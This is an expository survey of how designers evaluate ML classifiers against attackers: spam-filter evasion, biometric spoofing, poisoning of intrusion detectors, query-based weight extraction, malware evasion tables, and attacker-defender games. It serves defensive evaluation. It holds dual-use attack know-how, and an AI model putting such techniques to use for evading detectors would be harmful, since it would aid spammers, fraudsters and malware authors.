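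Biggio and colleagues expect the random drawing to add about as much statistical error as it does in ordinary cross-validation. They consider this error usually negligible compared with the errors from limited training data, biased learning algorithms and noisy examples. Drawing a larger test set from the same few attack samples would therefore not make the evaluation much more reliable.

### Choosing between eight spam filters

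Biggio and colleagues tried the procedure on three applications. For spam filtering, they used the 20,000 earliest emails in TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. They trained on the first 10,000 and tested on the next 10,000. They compared two learning algorithms that assign a weight to each word, logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM). They ran each algorithm with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words, which made eight filters.

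The simulated spammer knew every weight and altered every spam email in the test set, using the same method as in the four-word example. Biggio and colleagues repeated the test, each time raising the limit on how many words the spammer could change.

Blocking a legitimate email is usually worse than letting a spam email through, so the evaluation covered only thresholds where a filter blocks at most 10% of legitimate email. The score is the area under that part of the curve plotting the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate email blocked. A perfect filter scores 0.1, and one that catches no spam scores zero.

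With no attack, the filters performed very similarly. Under attack, their scores fell at very different rates, and logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly did best at every attack strength. A designer could therefore gain security by choosing it, without losing accuracy.

Even so, each filter's score reached zero after between 30 and 50 word changes. The choice of filter therefore matters only if spammers are unwilling or unable to change that many words. The simulation can't be used to determine this, because it changes a list of features rather than an actual email. Nobody checked whether a message with 40 altered words would still persuade anyone to buy something.

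### Faking one of two biometric traits

Biggio and colleagues next tested a login system that checks both a face and a fingerprint. They simulated impostors who faked only one of the two, to test the common belief that such systems were safer against fakes because an impostor would have to fake both.

The system compares each trait with a stored record of the user and produces a matching score. For each score, it divides the likelihood of that score for the genuine user by its likelihood for an impostor. It then multiplies the two ratios and accepts the person if the product reaches a threshold. Multiplying the ratios makes the system vulnerable because one very high ratio can outweigh a low one. Suppose the threshold is 100 and an impostor's own face gives a ratio of 1/50. A copied fingerprint with a ratio of 10,000 would raise the product to 200, and the system would let the impostor in.

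The data came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and covered 517 users. Each user had one genuine score and 516 impostor scores per trait, making 266,772 impostor samples. Biggio and colleagues used 80% of the samples for training and 20% for testing. Their simulated impostor knew whom to impersonate and which traits the system checked, but not how it combined the scores.

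To simulate a fake fingerprint, they replaced the impostor's fingerprint score with a genuine user's score, and they did the same for faces. This assumes a perfect fake, one that matches as well as the real finger or face. They acknowledged that this assumption might be too pessimistic, and researchers later tested it against actual fakes.

At a threshold that accepts 90% of genuine users, the results were:

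| Attack | Share of impostors accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Perfect fake of the face | About 10% |
| Perfect fake of the fingerprint | About 70% |

The system still accepts 90% of genuine users in every case, because the attack changes only what impostors submit. Copying the fingerprint is probably more damaging than copying the face because the system relies more on the fingerprint. If perfect fakes are realistic, adding a face check to a fingerprint reader does little to stop someone who can copy a fingerprint.

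The impostor needed far less knowledge than the simulated spammer. Hiding the threshold or the formula would not have helped, because the impostor did not know them.

### Poisoning an intrusion detector

The last experiment used the poisoning attack with shuffled packets, in which the attacker plants harmless packets with the same byte counts as a planned intrusion. The detector was a one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around normal traffic and flags anything outside it as suspicious. The designer had to choose γ, which controls how far each training packet's influence extends. Biggio and colleagues compared γ = 0.5, where the influence is narrow, with γ = 0.01, where it is broad.

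The data set contained 1,699,822 legitimate packets, which a web server had collected over five days in 2006, and 205 malicious ones. The detector's training set initially contained the first 20,000 legitimate packets from day one. The test set contained the first 20,000 from day two and all the malicious packets. Attack samples were then gradually added to the training set until they made up half of it.

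The simulated attacker knew that the detector counted bytes and learned only from normal traffic, but did not know its training data or parameters. Without shuffling any actual packets, Biggio and colleagues simulated the result of perfect shuffling by giving the attack samples the same byte counts as the malicious packets in the test set.

With clean training data, γ = 0.5 did slightly better than γ = 0.01, so a designer using an ordinary evaluation would have favoured it. But it did worse once about 1% of the training data was poisoned, which is only about 200 planted packets alongside the 20,000 legitimate ones. With γ = 0.01, performance hardly changed until the poisoned share passed 30%, and even then it fell only slightly.

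The narrow setting fails because the model forms a separate peak around each training packet, including the planted ones, so it accepts intrusions that resemble the planted packets. With the broad setting, a few unusual packets barely change the model's overall shape.

Biggio and colleagues recommend γ = 0.01 unless the designer thinks it unrealistic for an attacker to supply more than 1% of the training data. This value slightly lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

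### Security evaluation curves

In all three applications, performance depends on what the attacker can do, and Biggio and colleagues varied this step by step for spam and intrusions. Biggio and Roli call the resulting graph a security evaluation curve. It plots performance against attack strength, such as the number of altered words or the share of poisoned data. The point at zero strength is the result of an ordinary evaluation.

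The four-word filter gives a simple curve when tested on four spam emails: one containing "free", one containing "winner", one containing both, and one containing both and "invoice". It catches all four if the spammer changes nothing, two if the spammer can change one word in each email, and none if the spammer can change two.

Biggio and Roli give the example of iCub, a humanoid robot whose vision system recognises 28 kinds of object. A defence that rejected images unlike the training examples worked against small changes to the images, though it made some extra mistakes when nobody was attacking. It failed against larger changes because the system's internal representation of an altered image had become indistinguishable from that of the object the attacker was imitating. Testing the defence only against small changes would have made it look much better than it was.

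Two systems' curves can also cross, as they do for the two values of γ at about 1% poisoned data. The same problem arises in current research on image classifiers, where researchers often rank classifiers by robust accuracy at a single limit on how much the attacker may change an image. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 20 defended classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When they varied the limit on the Euclidean size of the change, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places in the ranking.

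They draw the curve by looking for the smallest change that makes the classifier misclassify each image. Robust accuracy at a given limit is then the share of images that are classified correctly and would need a change larger than the limit to be misclassified. But attacks on a neural network usually find a change that works without proving it is the smallest. The measured curve can therefore be too high, and a classifier may look robust only because the attack was weak. The four-word filter doesn't have this problem, because ranking the weights gives the exact answer.

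To reduce the error, Scionis and colleagues run several attacks and keep the best result for each image. They measure computation in queries, which are forward or backward passes through the network. They compared this combination with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 13 classifiers they had held back for testing. With a limit of 12,000 queries, and again using Euclidean distance, the combination came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best known attack curve on 12 of the 13. That curve combines the best results from all the attacks in their collection, so a new attack could still lower it.

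They also propose ranking defences by the area under the curve, which avoids choosing a limit. This makes the ranking more stable, but it gives equal weight to every attack strength in the range. A designer who has reason to expect only small changes should still look at the part of the curve that covers them.

### What the designer assumes and what the data supply

Each of the 2014 experiments combines real data with assumptions about an attacker whom nobody had observed:

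| Experiment | Assumed | Taken from real data | Produced by the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | The spammer knows all the weights and alters every spam email, up to a chosen number of words | Emails, and the share of them that are spam | Altered lists of words |
| Login | Every impostor makes a perfect copy of one trait | Matching scores from 517 users | Impostor scores with one genuine score swapped in |
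| Intrusion | The attacker supplies up to a chosen share of the training data, and the planted packets have the same byte counts as later intrusions | Normal packets and 205 malicious ones | Training sets with planted samples |

The performance figures measure what happens if the assumptions hold. For instance, the 70% acceptance rate is for impostors who all have perfect fake fingerprints. It does not estimate how many impostors will get in once the system is in use, since that also depends on how many can make a good fake. Even under the same assumptions, the figures could change with other users or emails.

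Attack strength is the least certain part of a simulated attack. The designer can calculate a filter's performance at 10, 20 and 40 altered words without knowing which of these a spammer will choose. Biggio and colleagues therefore test a range of strengths, which gives a conditional forecast for each strength instead of one uncertain forecast. They test poisoning only up to half of the training data because they think it unrealistic for an attacker to control the majority.

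The designer can often make a good decision without knowing the attack strength. Logistic regression with 20,000 words was the best filter across the range of attack strengths, so the designer didn't need to guess how many words spammers would change. Choosing γ does require guessing whether an attacker could supply more than about 1% of the traffic, but this is an easy guess. A rough answer is enough, and choosing the safer setting unnecessarily does little harm.

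The procedure is most useful for comparing designs. An error in the adversary model may affect all the designs similarly and leave their order unchanged, although crossing curves show that this will not always happen. The absolute figures are less dependable because they rely on every assumption in the model.

The designer can also use simulated attacks to improve the system, by adding the attack samples to the training data, choosing features that are harder to manipulate, or filtering suspicious examples out of the training set. Biggio and colleagues treat the design of secure classifiers as a separate problem, and report encouraging but only preliminary results from applying their method to it.

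### Software for simulating attacks

Corona, Biggio and Maiorca (2016) wrote *AdversariaLib* at the University of Cagliari, where the 2014 procedure originated. They believe it is the first open-source library to implement the procedure. A single script splits the data, trains the classifiers, attacks each one and stores the results. The library can also simulate an attacker who doesn't know the classifier's parameters. This attacker collects similar data, labels it using the real classifier, trains a substitute on it and attacks the substitute. The library came with only one attack, gradient-based evasion, and users had to add any others.

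Its much broader successor, *secml* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2019), includes both evasion and poisoning attacks and built-in functions for drawing security evaluation curves. It also lets the designer restrict what the attacker can change. In one demonstration, an attack made a neural network mistake a race car for a tiger by altering only the pixels of the car's licence plate.

The group's current library, SecML-Torch, is for models built with the PyTorch software. *SecML-Torch Library*, its version 1.4 page in the Python package index PyPI, lists three built-in evasion attacks and two kinds of poisoning, which are planting backdoors and changing the labels of training examples. The library can also combine several attacks and keep the worst result for each input. It relies on external libraries, including Foolbox, for other evasion attacks.

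This reliance could become a problem, because many such tools no longer receive updates. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 of them on GitHub. They counted a tool as active if its developers had changed the main version of the code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Only five were active: SecML-Torch, the related SecML-Malware, ASTRA-RL, LLMart and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Another 22 were inactive, including Foolbox and the well-known CleverHans, and the owner of the remaining tool had archived it. The researchers estimate that half of such projects become inactive within about 3.4 years of their first code change.

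Attacks improve, so a designer who runs only old ones may overestimate how well the system performs under attack, even if the inactive tools still work. Two implementations of the same attack can also give different results, so the choice of software matters even among current tools. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks by how well they reveal a model's worst case.

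By Owotogbe and colleagues' count, 89.1% of the attacks the tools support are evasion attacks, so a designer worried about poisoning has far fewer to choose from. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is the largest of the active tools, with 74 attacks and 37 defences. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229*, an entry in a public list of software flaws, describes how versions of the toolbox up to 1.20.1 could run an attacker's code when loading a malicious model file for evaluation.

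Software makes attacks much easier to run, but the designer still has to supply the adversary model. The example on the SecML-Torch page limits the attacker to changes of Euclidean size 0.4 and runs the attack for 100 steps. The library will calculate robust accuracy for any other limit the designer chooses, whether or not a real attacker would face it.

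## What designers cannot know about an attacker in advance

Designers who simulate an attack know their own system well, but most of their description of the attacker is a guess they have to make before anyone has attacked.

### Goals that the measured error leaves out

Simulations usually count an attack as successful only if the model gives a wrong answer. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask who would gain from such an error. Many papers justify research on tiny image changes with the example of an attacker who alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. But an attacker who wants cars to crash at a junction can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Stop signs also blow over in the wind, so designers have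 to make the car handle missing signs anyway. Robust accuracy on slightly altered signs does not measure how well the car does this.

In other cases a person checks the model's output. A fraudster might alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount, but the bank will reverse the payment when a teller compares the image with the transaction. Someone who has to get past both a face recognition system and a guard would rather wear a good prosthetic disguise than glasses that fool only the software.

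Phishing pages, which imitate a known company's website to steal passwords, also have to fool a detector and a person. For *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023), Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues obtained hundreds of real phishing pages that had got past a security company's detector. They showed a selection to 126 people who did not know the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived almost everyone, including IT experts, but most users easily recognised others. Most of the pages the company supplied were poorly made. Two detectors could therefore miss the same number of pages and leave users with very different losses.

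Designers are unlikely to anticipate some attackers' goals. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 139 people who work with machine learning. One respondent said that a partner company's employees, who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. This is a poisoning attack by people with authorised access, who apparently wanted to keep their jobs. A threat model that assumed an outsider poisoning the data for profit would not have covered it.

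### What an attacker can find out

A single leak can give an attacker details of a system that its designers chose not to publish, so a design that assumes the attacker knows little may rest on a false assumption. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) discusses incidents from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. In one, an attacker could have used information leaked from the face recognition company Clearview AI to download details of its models. Anyone with a copy of a model can test as many inputs on it as they like without the owner seeing the attempts.

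Without a leak, an attacker can still learn from the system's answers. The four-word spam filter described earlier has weights of +2.0 for "free", +1.5 for "winner", −1.8 for "meeting" and −1.0 for "invoice", and a constant of −0.5. If the filter returned its scores, an attacker could work out all five numbers by sending five emails. A blank email scores −0.5, which is the constant. An email containing only "free" scores 1.5, so the weight for "free" is 2.0. The attacker can find the other three weights the same way, with one email for each word.

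A filter that returns only "spam" or "legitimate" reveals less. The spammer can still learn that "meeting" is a better word to add than "invoice", because a message with "free" and "meeting" gets through (score −0.3) while one with "free" and "invoice" does not (score 0.5).

Attackers can do more than this with larger models. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker can use queries to copy a model's behaviour, work out whether a particular record was in its training data, or infer parts of its internal structure.

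How much an attacker learns depends on how many queries they can make. In their 2023 survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues found that organisations generally either let outsiders query a model and see its outputs or give them no access at all. They also concluded that research on black-box evasion and model copying assumes impractically many queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reaches a similar conclusion from direct attacks on commercial cloud services. Earlier studies had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks were less effective against these services.

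A skilled person may not need many queries. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their own expertise. The winning team was the last to submit its solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the number of queries is a poor measure of effort.

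Designers can make queries less useful to an attacker. Facebook's spam detection system, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has several layers, the first of which are meant to stop attacks that depend on volume, including large numbers of queries. The system delays its answer and combines the outputs of several layers, so a spammer cannot easily tell which layer caught a message. A designer can also limit the number of queries per account, but won't know how many accounts an attacker will open.

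### Changing a file and changing its features

A model computes on numbers, which make up its feature space. The attacker has to change the real object those numbers come from, such as a file, an email or a face. Researchers call the set of possible objects the problem space. A simulation that changes only the numbers can overestimate or underestimate what the attacker can do.

Suppose a simple malware detector checks four features of a program. It adds 2.0 if the program calls the operating system's encryption function, 1.5 if it contains a readable ransom note, and 1.2 if it contains long stretches of arithmetic code. It subtracts 1.0 if the program has a settings window. It then subtracts 0.5 from every total and flags any program that scores zero or more. A piece of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money, has only the first two features, so it scores 3.0.

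| Version of the ransomware | Features changed | Score | Flagged? | Does it still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 3.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Encryption call and ransom note removed | 2 | −0.5 | No | No |
| Note scrambled, and the author's own encryption code replaces the call | 3 | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Whole program encrypted, with a decryption routine and a settings window added | 4 | −0.3 | No | Yes |

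A simulated attacker who may change two features will remove the encryption call and the ransom note, and the designer will conclude that two changes defeat the detector. But ransomware is useless if it cannot encrypt, so a real attacker has to write new encryption code, and the arithmetic in that code raises the score again. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) introduces the term "side-effect features" for changes that accompany the ones the attacker wanted. The simulated attacker was too strong because it could avoid them.

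The same simulation is also too narrow. Its limit of two changes excludes the last version in the table, which gets past the detector and still works. In a real detector with thousands of features, encrypting the program might change hundreds of them at once, and the malware author would only need to run a tool. Gilmer and colleagues point out that sophisticated malware authors already encrypt their programs and vary the decryption routine. They find it implausible that such authors would start from a randomly chosen malicious file and make only small changes to the defender's features.

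Network traffic has similar constraints. An attacker who sends more packets usually also changes the number of bytes and the length of the connection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, gives these correlations as one reason attacks computed from a model's gradients are impractical against such detectors.

For other kinds of input, the limits depend on who will see the result. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they must preserve:

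| What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody may be able to see any change to a given input | They found no convincing example |
| A given input's content must survive | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| The input must look or sound normal | A disguise worn past security guards |
| The input must deliver some content or function | Spam or malware |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

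Most of the defence papers reviewed came closest to the first row. In those papers, the attacker received a random image and could change it only slightly. People who stream boxing matches illegally have far more freedom, because viewers will put up with a cropped picture or a video of a television screen.

Attackers can often choose their starting point too. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Some defences against small changes to inputs make this attack easier because they reduce the model's accuracy on unmodified ones.

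### What real attackers do

Evidence from deployed systems could replace some of the designers' guesswork, but such evidence is scarce, and each collection of it misses some kinds of attacker.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or used gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system looks for phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples, and an expert had to decide. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found techniques that attackers have used for decades, such as blurring, cropping and misspelling. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* includes screenshots of 100 of these evasive pages.

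The company's system sent experts only the pages it was unsure about, so they would never have seen a page that an attacker had optimised until the detector was confident it was harmless. The data therefore show that old tricks can still cause problems for a commercial detector, but they don't rule out better attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues are more careful about this than their title, and answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

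Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, avoided this selection by running detectors themselves on 451,514 phishing websites reported between July 2021 and July 2023. They tested seven detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of known brands, and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages exploited the order of a detector's steps, for instance by leaving out the login form it looks for. Others had logos or layouts that the detector confused with harmless ones. A third group used simple tricks, such as recolouring or removing a logo. One page replaced the "facebook" logo with "FACEBOOK" in a different font.

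These failures show what gets past the detectors, but the attackers' intentions are harder to judge. A criminal who leaves out a logo may be evading a detector or may just be careless. Ji and colleagues also retrained the detectors for the study, so the attackers could not have tested their pages against those exact versions.

In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every layer of security at five companies over ten months. They had to build software to get round the attackers' cloaking, which hides malicious content from automatic scanners. An attacker who hides a page from the scanner doesn't need to change how a classifier scores it. The collection contains only messages that employees recognised and reported, so the most convincing ones may be missing.

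Surveys can uncover incidents that never become public. In Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey, 24 of the 139 practitioners said that somebody had circumvented their AI systems. Only five described an attack on machine learning itself, three of them evasion and two poisoning. Two of the evasion cases were image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the practitioners doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Another participant had watched users test which comments triggered an abuse filter and share what they learned. Many of the other replies were too vague to classify.

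Lists of known attacks are also biased. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, and finds that many had no malicious attacker. In some, academics attacked a working product to show that it was possible.

More recent work has not settled the question. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new field data. It argues that the most practical attacks are blind changes, which an attacker makes without knowing or querying the model.

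Gradient-based tests are relevant even when an attacker has no access to gradients. Such an attacker can make random changes, keep the ones that help and repeat. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) treats this as much the same strategy as its own gradient-based attack, with random guesses in place of the gradient. Gradients can help an evaluator quickly find weaknesses that an attacker might find slowly.

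The field evidence supports including familiar, low-effort tricks in the adversary model. It is much less useful for estimating how often each trick will occur, or for ruling out tricks that take more effort.

### Simulating an attacker's decisions

ADVISE, short for ADversary VIew Security Evaluation, shows how much a designer would have to know to predict an attacker's behaviour. LeMay, Ford and colleagues, in *Model-based Security Metrics using ADversary VIew Security Evaluation (ADVISE)*, developed it for computer networks in general. It simulates an attacker who chooses one step at a time, such as stealing a password or logging in to an internal network, until the simulation's time runs out. These are the inputs:

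| Part of the model | What the analyst must supply |
|---|---|
| System | Every attack step, the places an attacker can gain access to, useful pieces of knowledge, relevant skills and possible goals |
| Each attack step | What the attacker needs first, how long the step takes (as a probability distribution), its cost, its possible outcomes, the probability of each outcome, the chance of detection with each outcome, and what the attacker gains |
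| Attacker | Initial access and knowledge, level in each skill, the value of each goal in money, the importance of cost, payoff and detection, a utility function for each of these three, and how many steps the attacker plans ahead |

The utility functions convert money and probabilities to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better for the attacker. The simulated attacker then scores each available step as

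*w*_C × (cost utility) + *w*_P × (payoff utility) + *w*_D × (detection utility),

and takes the step with the highest score. The three weights describe the attacker's preferences. Doing nothing is always one of the options.

A small change in the weights can reverse the forecast. Suppose an attack has utilities of 0.5 for cost, 0.9 for payoff and 0.3 for detection. Doing nothing is free and undetectable but gains nothing, so its utilities are 1, 0 and 1. For a lone hacker with weights of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, the attack scores 0.58 and doing nothing scores 0.60, so the hacker does not attack. If the weights are really 0.20, 0.45 and 0.35, the attack scores 0.61 and doing nothing scores 0.55, so the hacker attacks.

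LeMay and colleagues used those first weights for a lone hacker in their case study, which compares two designs for an industrial control system. In one design, the server that stores operating data sits in the company's office network. In the other it sits in a separate buffer network. They simulated five attackers for 500 minutes each, all planning four steps ahead:

| Weight on | Nation-state | Lone hacker | Terrorist organisation | Disgruntled employee or administrator |
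|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| High payoff | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Avoiding detection | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The buffer network slowed the nation-state down and deterred the lone hacker, for whom doing nothing became the best choice. It also stopped the ordinary employee, who lacked the technical skill to reach the server. The administrator got in as easily as before. The terrorist organisation was after a different server, which the buffer network did not protect.

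Some of these results depend little on exact numbers. For example, the buffer network does not protect a server that attackers reach by another route. The result for the lone hacker is more sensitive to the numbers, because it depends on a comparison, like the one above, between attacking and doing nothing.

The model of the simpler design has 18 attack steps. Even if each step can only succeed or fail, the analyst needs at least five numbers for it: a time, a cost, a probability of success and two probabilities of detection. That makes at least 90 numbers before the analyst describes any attacker. LeMay and colleagues expect experts on the system and its adversaries to supply them. The case study does not compare the forecasts with recorded attacks.

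Research on attacks gives designers few figures for the money and effort that an attack on a machine learning system would take. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 that the four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none measured the human effort involved.

ADVISE can still help a designer compare systems and see which assumptions matter. Keefe and Sanders (2016) present it as one of three ways to learn how attackers will treat a system. The other two are expert review, which they call current best practice, and "Deploy it and find out", which they call unavoidable.

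### Perfect fakes and real ones

Biometric systems offer a rare chance to check an assumption about attackers against real attacks. The 2014 login experiment assumed that every fake was perfect. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues had already tested that assumption in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (2012), using several data sets that included actual fakes.

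Their results confirmed that faking one trait can be enough, but showed that assuming a perfect fake can be too pessimistic. A designer who relies on that assumption may make the system stricter than necessary, for example by setting a threshold that rejects more genuine users.

Akhtar's 2012 thesis, *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, examines where the assumption of a perfect fake fails. The fake fingerprints were made of latex, silicone, gelatine or alginate, and the fake faces came from photographs. How closely these resembled a perfect fake depended on the trait, the matching algorithm and the method of making the fake, so no single correction would turn the worst-case figure into a realistic one.

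The error could be large. The 2014 acceptance rate of about 70% for impostors holds only if every fake fingerprint is perfect. If half of the fakes matched as well as a real finger and the rest matched no better than a stranger's, the system would accept about 35%.

Akhtar proposes considering fakes of a range of qualities instead of assuming a perfect one. A single number, the attack strength, represents everything that affects a fake's quality, including the material, the sensor and the attacker's skill. The designer can then simulate the scores of fakes of any quality from ordinary genuine and impostor scores, without making any fakes. In tests against real fakes, the simulated scores were a good approximation, and the method correctly ranked different ways of combining face and fingerprint scores. The designer still has to judge which attack strengths real impostors will reach, and a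 new material could change that judgement.

### Assuming the worst

A designer might argue that nobody needs to predict an attacker's preferences, skills or budget, because a system that withstands the worst possible attacker will withstand every weaker one.

Assuming the worst case works well for an attacker's knowledge. An attacker who knows everything about a system can do whatever a less informed attacker can, so a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker holds against the others too. The assumption works only partly for goals. In Cárdenas and Baras's alarm example, an attacker with a different aim could not push the operator's error above the calculated limit, but that limit covers only the error the analyst chose to measure. For example, a limit on how often a car misreads altered stop signs does not limit the harm from a missing sign.

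The reply fails for capability because the worst case is the most damaging action in some set, and someone has to define that set. Gilmer and colleagues demonstrate this with a defence for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its designers had trained the model to withstand any change of up to 0.3 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. By 2018 many researchers had tried to break it within that limit, and none had succeeded.

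The defence had withstood attacks by experts who knew everything about it, but its robust accuracy fell to zero when Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and altered only the background, leaving the digit easy to read. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle, which requires no knowledge of the model. Half the time, this produced an error within six queries.

Enlarging the set of actions the attacker is allowed helps only up to a point. If the attacker can do anything, no defence can work, and designers can't use the evaluation to tell a good system from a bad one. Gilmer and colleagues therefore ask for adversary models in which the attacker has real limits but can still do damage. To choose those limits, designers need to know about attackers, which worst-case analysis was supposed to make unnecessary.

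Whether preparing for the worst is worthwhile also depends on how often attacks happen, because a defence can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by 4 percentage points and raises it on attacked inputs by 36. It improves overall accuracy only if attacks make up more than 10% of all inputs (4/(4 + 36)). In an example that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce from other research, this threshold was 7.1%. A designer may set a lower threshold if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake, but that requires an estimate of the harm.

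It is also hard for designers to list every action an attacker might take, because some attacks make sense only once a defence exists. Spammers had no reason to put their messages inside images until filters began scanning the text.

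## Attackers who respond to the design, and the cost of computing their best attack

A designer who knows the attacker's exact goals, knowledge and abilities may still fail to predict the attack, because the attacker can change plans after seeing the design. Even against a fixed design, finding the attacker's best move, or proving that no successful move exists, may take more computation than anyone has available.

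### One reply from each side

The simulated spammer in the 2014 experiments attacked fixed filters, but in an arms race each side responds to the other. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treat this as a game and work out one move for each side.

The spammer moves first, against a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the scores of the words in an email, much like the four-word filter described earlier. Each change to the email has a cost to the spammer, and delivery is worth a fixed amount. The spammer finds the set of changes with the lowest total cost that gets the email through, and makes them only if that cost is less than delivery is worth.

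The designer replies by working out what spam will look like after those changes. The new filter estimates the probability of seeing an email *x*′ among spam as

P_A(*x*′|spam) = Σ P(*x*|spam),

where the sum covers every email *x* that the spammer would turn into *x*′, including *x*′ itself if the spammer would leave it alone.

Against the four-word filter, the spammer's best two changes turn an email containing "free" and "winner" into one containing "winner" and "meeting", which gets through. Suppose that spam and legitimate email are equally common, and that before the attack 200 in every 1,000 spam emails contained just "free" and "winner", while 1 in every 1,000 spam emails and 5 in every 1,000 legitimate ones contained just "winner" and "meeting". An ordinary count for "winner" and "meeting" is 1 spam email to 5 legitimate ones, so the combination looks harmless. The adjusted count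 includes the 200 emails the spammer would change, making it 201 to 5, so the filter blocks the combination.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on a collection of 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate ones, counting a blocked legitimate email as ten times as bad as a missed spam email:

| What the spammer does | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
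| Nothing | 94 | Not tested |
| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds up to 200 characters of words | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter blocked two legitimate emails in each test, and the adjusted filter never blocked more than one.

But the adjusted filter is the best reply only to a spammer who believes the old filter is still running. That spammer would always disguise an email containing "free" and "winner", so the formula gives a probability of zero that such an email is spam. A spammer who found out about the adjustment could send the original message unchanged, and the filter would let it in.

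The formal analysis stops after these two moves. Dalvi and colleagues also simulated further rounds, in which the spammer could only add words and kept learning an approximation of the latest filter. The two sides kept cycling through the same strategies. The spammer added innocent words, so the next filter stopped treating them as innocent. The spammer then dropped them, the following filter treated them as innocent again, and the spammer started using them again.

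A stable outcome would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists if each possible change to an email either reduces the attacker's payoff by one unit or is impossible. Finding it requires the exact probability of every possible email, which neither side has. In general, the calculation is infeasible because there are too many filters to consider. Four yes-or-no features allow 16 emails and 65,536 filters, and with ten features the number of filters has 309 digits.

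### A game with two routes

Choosing at random can stop this kind of cycle. Suppose an attacker can enter a network by route A or route B, and the designer can watch only one of them closely. The designer detects attacks with these probabilities:

| | Attacker uses A | Attacker uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Designer watches A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Designer watches B | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the designer always watches A, the attacker uses B and the designer detects 20% of attacks. If the designer always watches B, the attacker uses A and the designer detects 40%.

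Now suppose the designer decides at random each day, watching A with probability *q*. The chance of detecting an attack is

0.9*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.5*q* on route A, and

0.2*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*) = 0.8 − 0.6*q* on route B.

These are equal when *q* = 4/11, so the designer should watch A about 36% of the time. The designer then detects about 58% of attacks whichever route the attacker uses. With any other *q*, one route becomes safer for the attacker. Knowing *q* doesn't help the attacker, as long as they can't find out which route the designer is watching that day. The designer can't guarantee a higher detection rate, because no policy detects more than about 58% of attacks when the attacker uses A 6/11 of the time.

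*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to protect classifiers with the same idea: divide the features into groups, train a classifier on each group and pick one at random for each input. Earlier researchers had found that giving every classifier an equal chance protects best against an active attacker. In the route game, though, an equal split would guarantee only 50%, because one route is easier to watch than the other.

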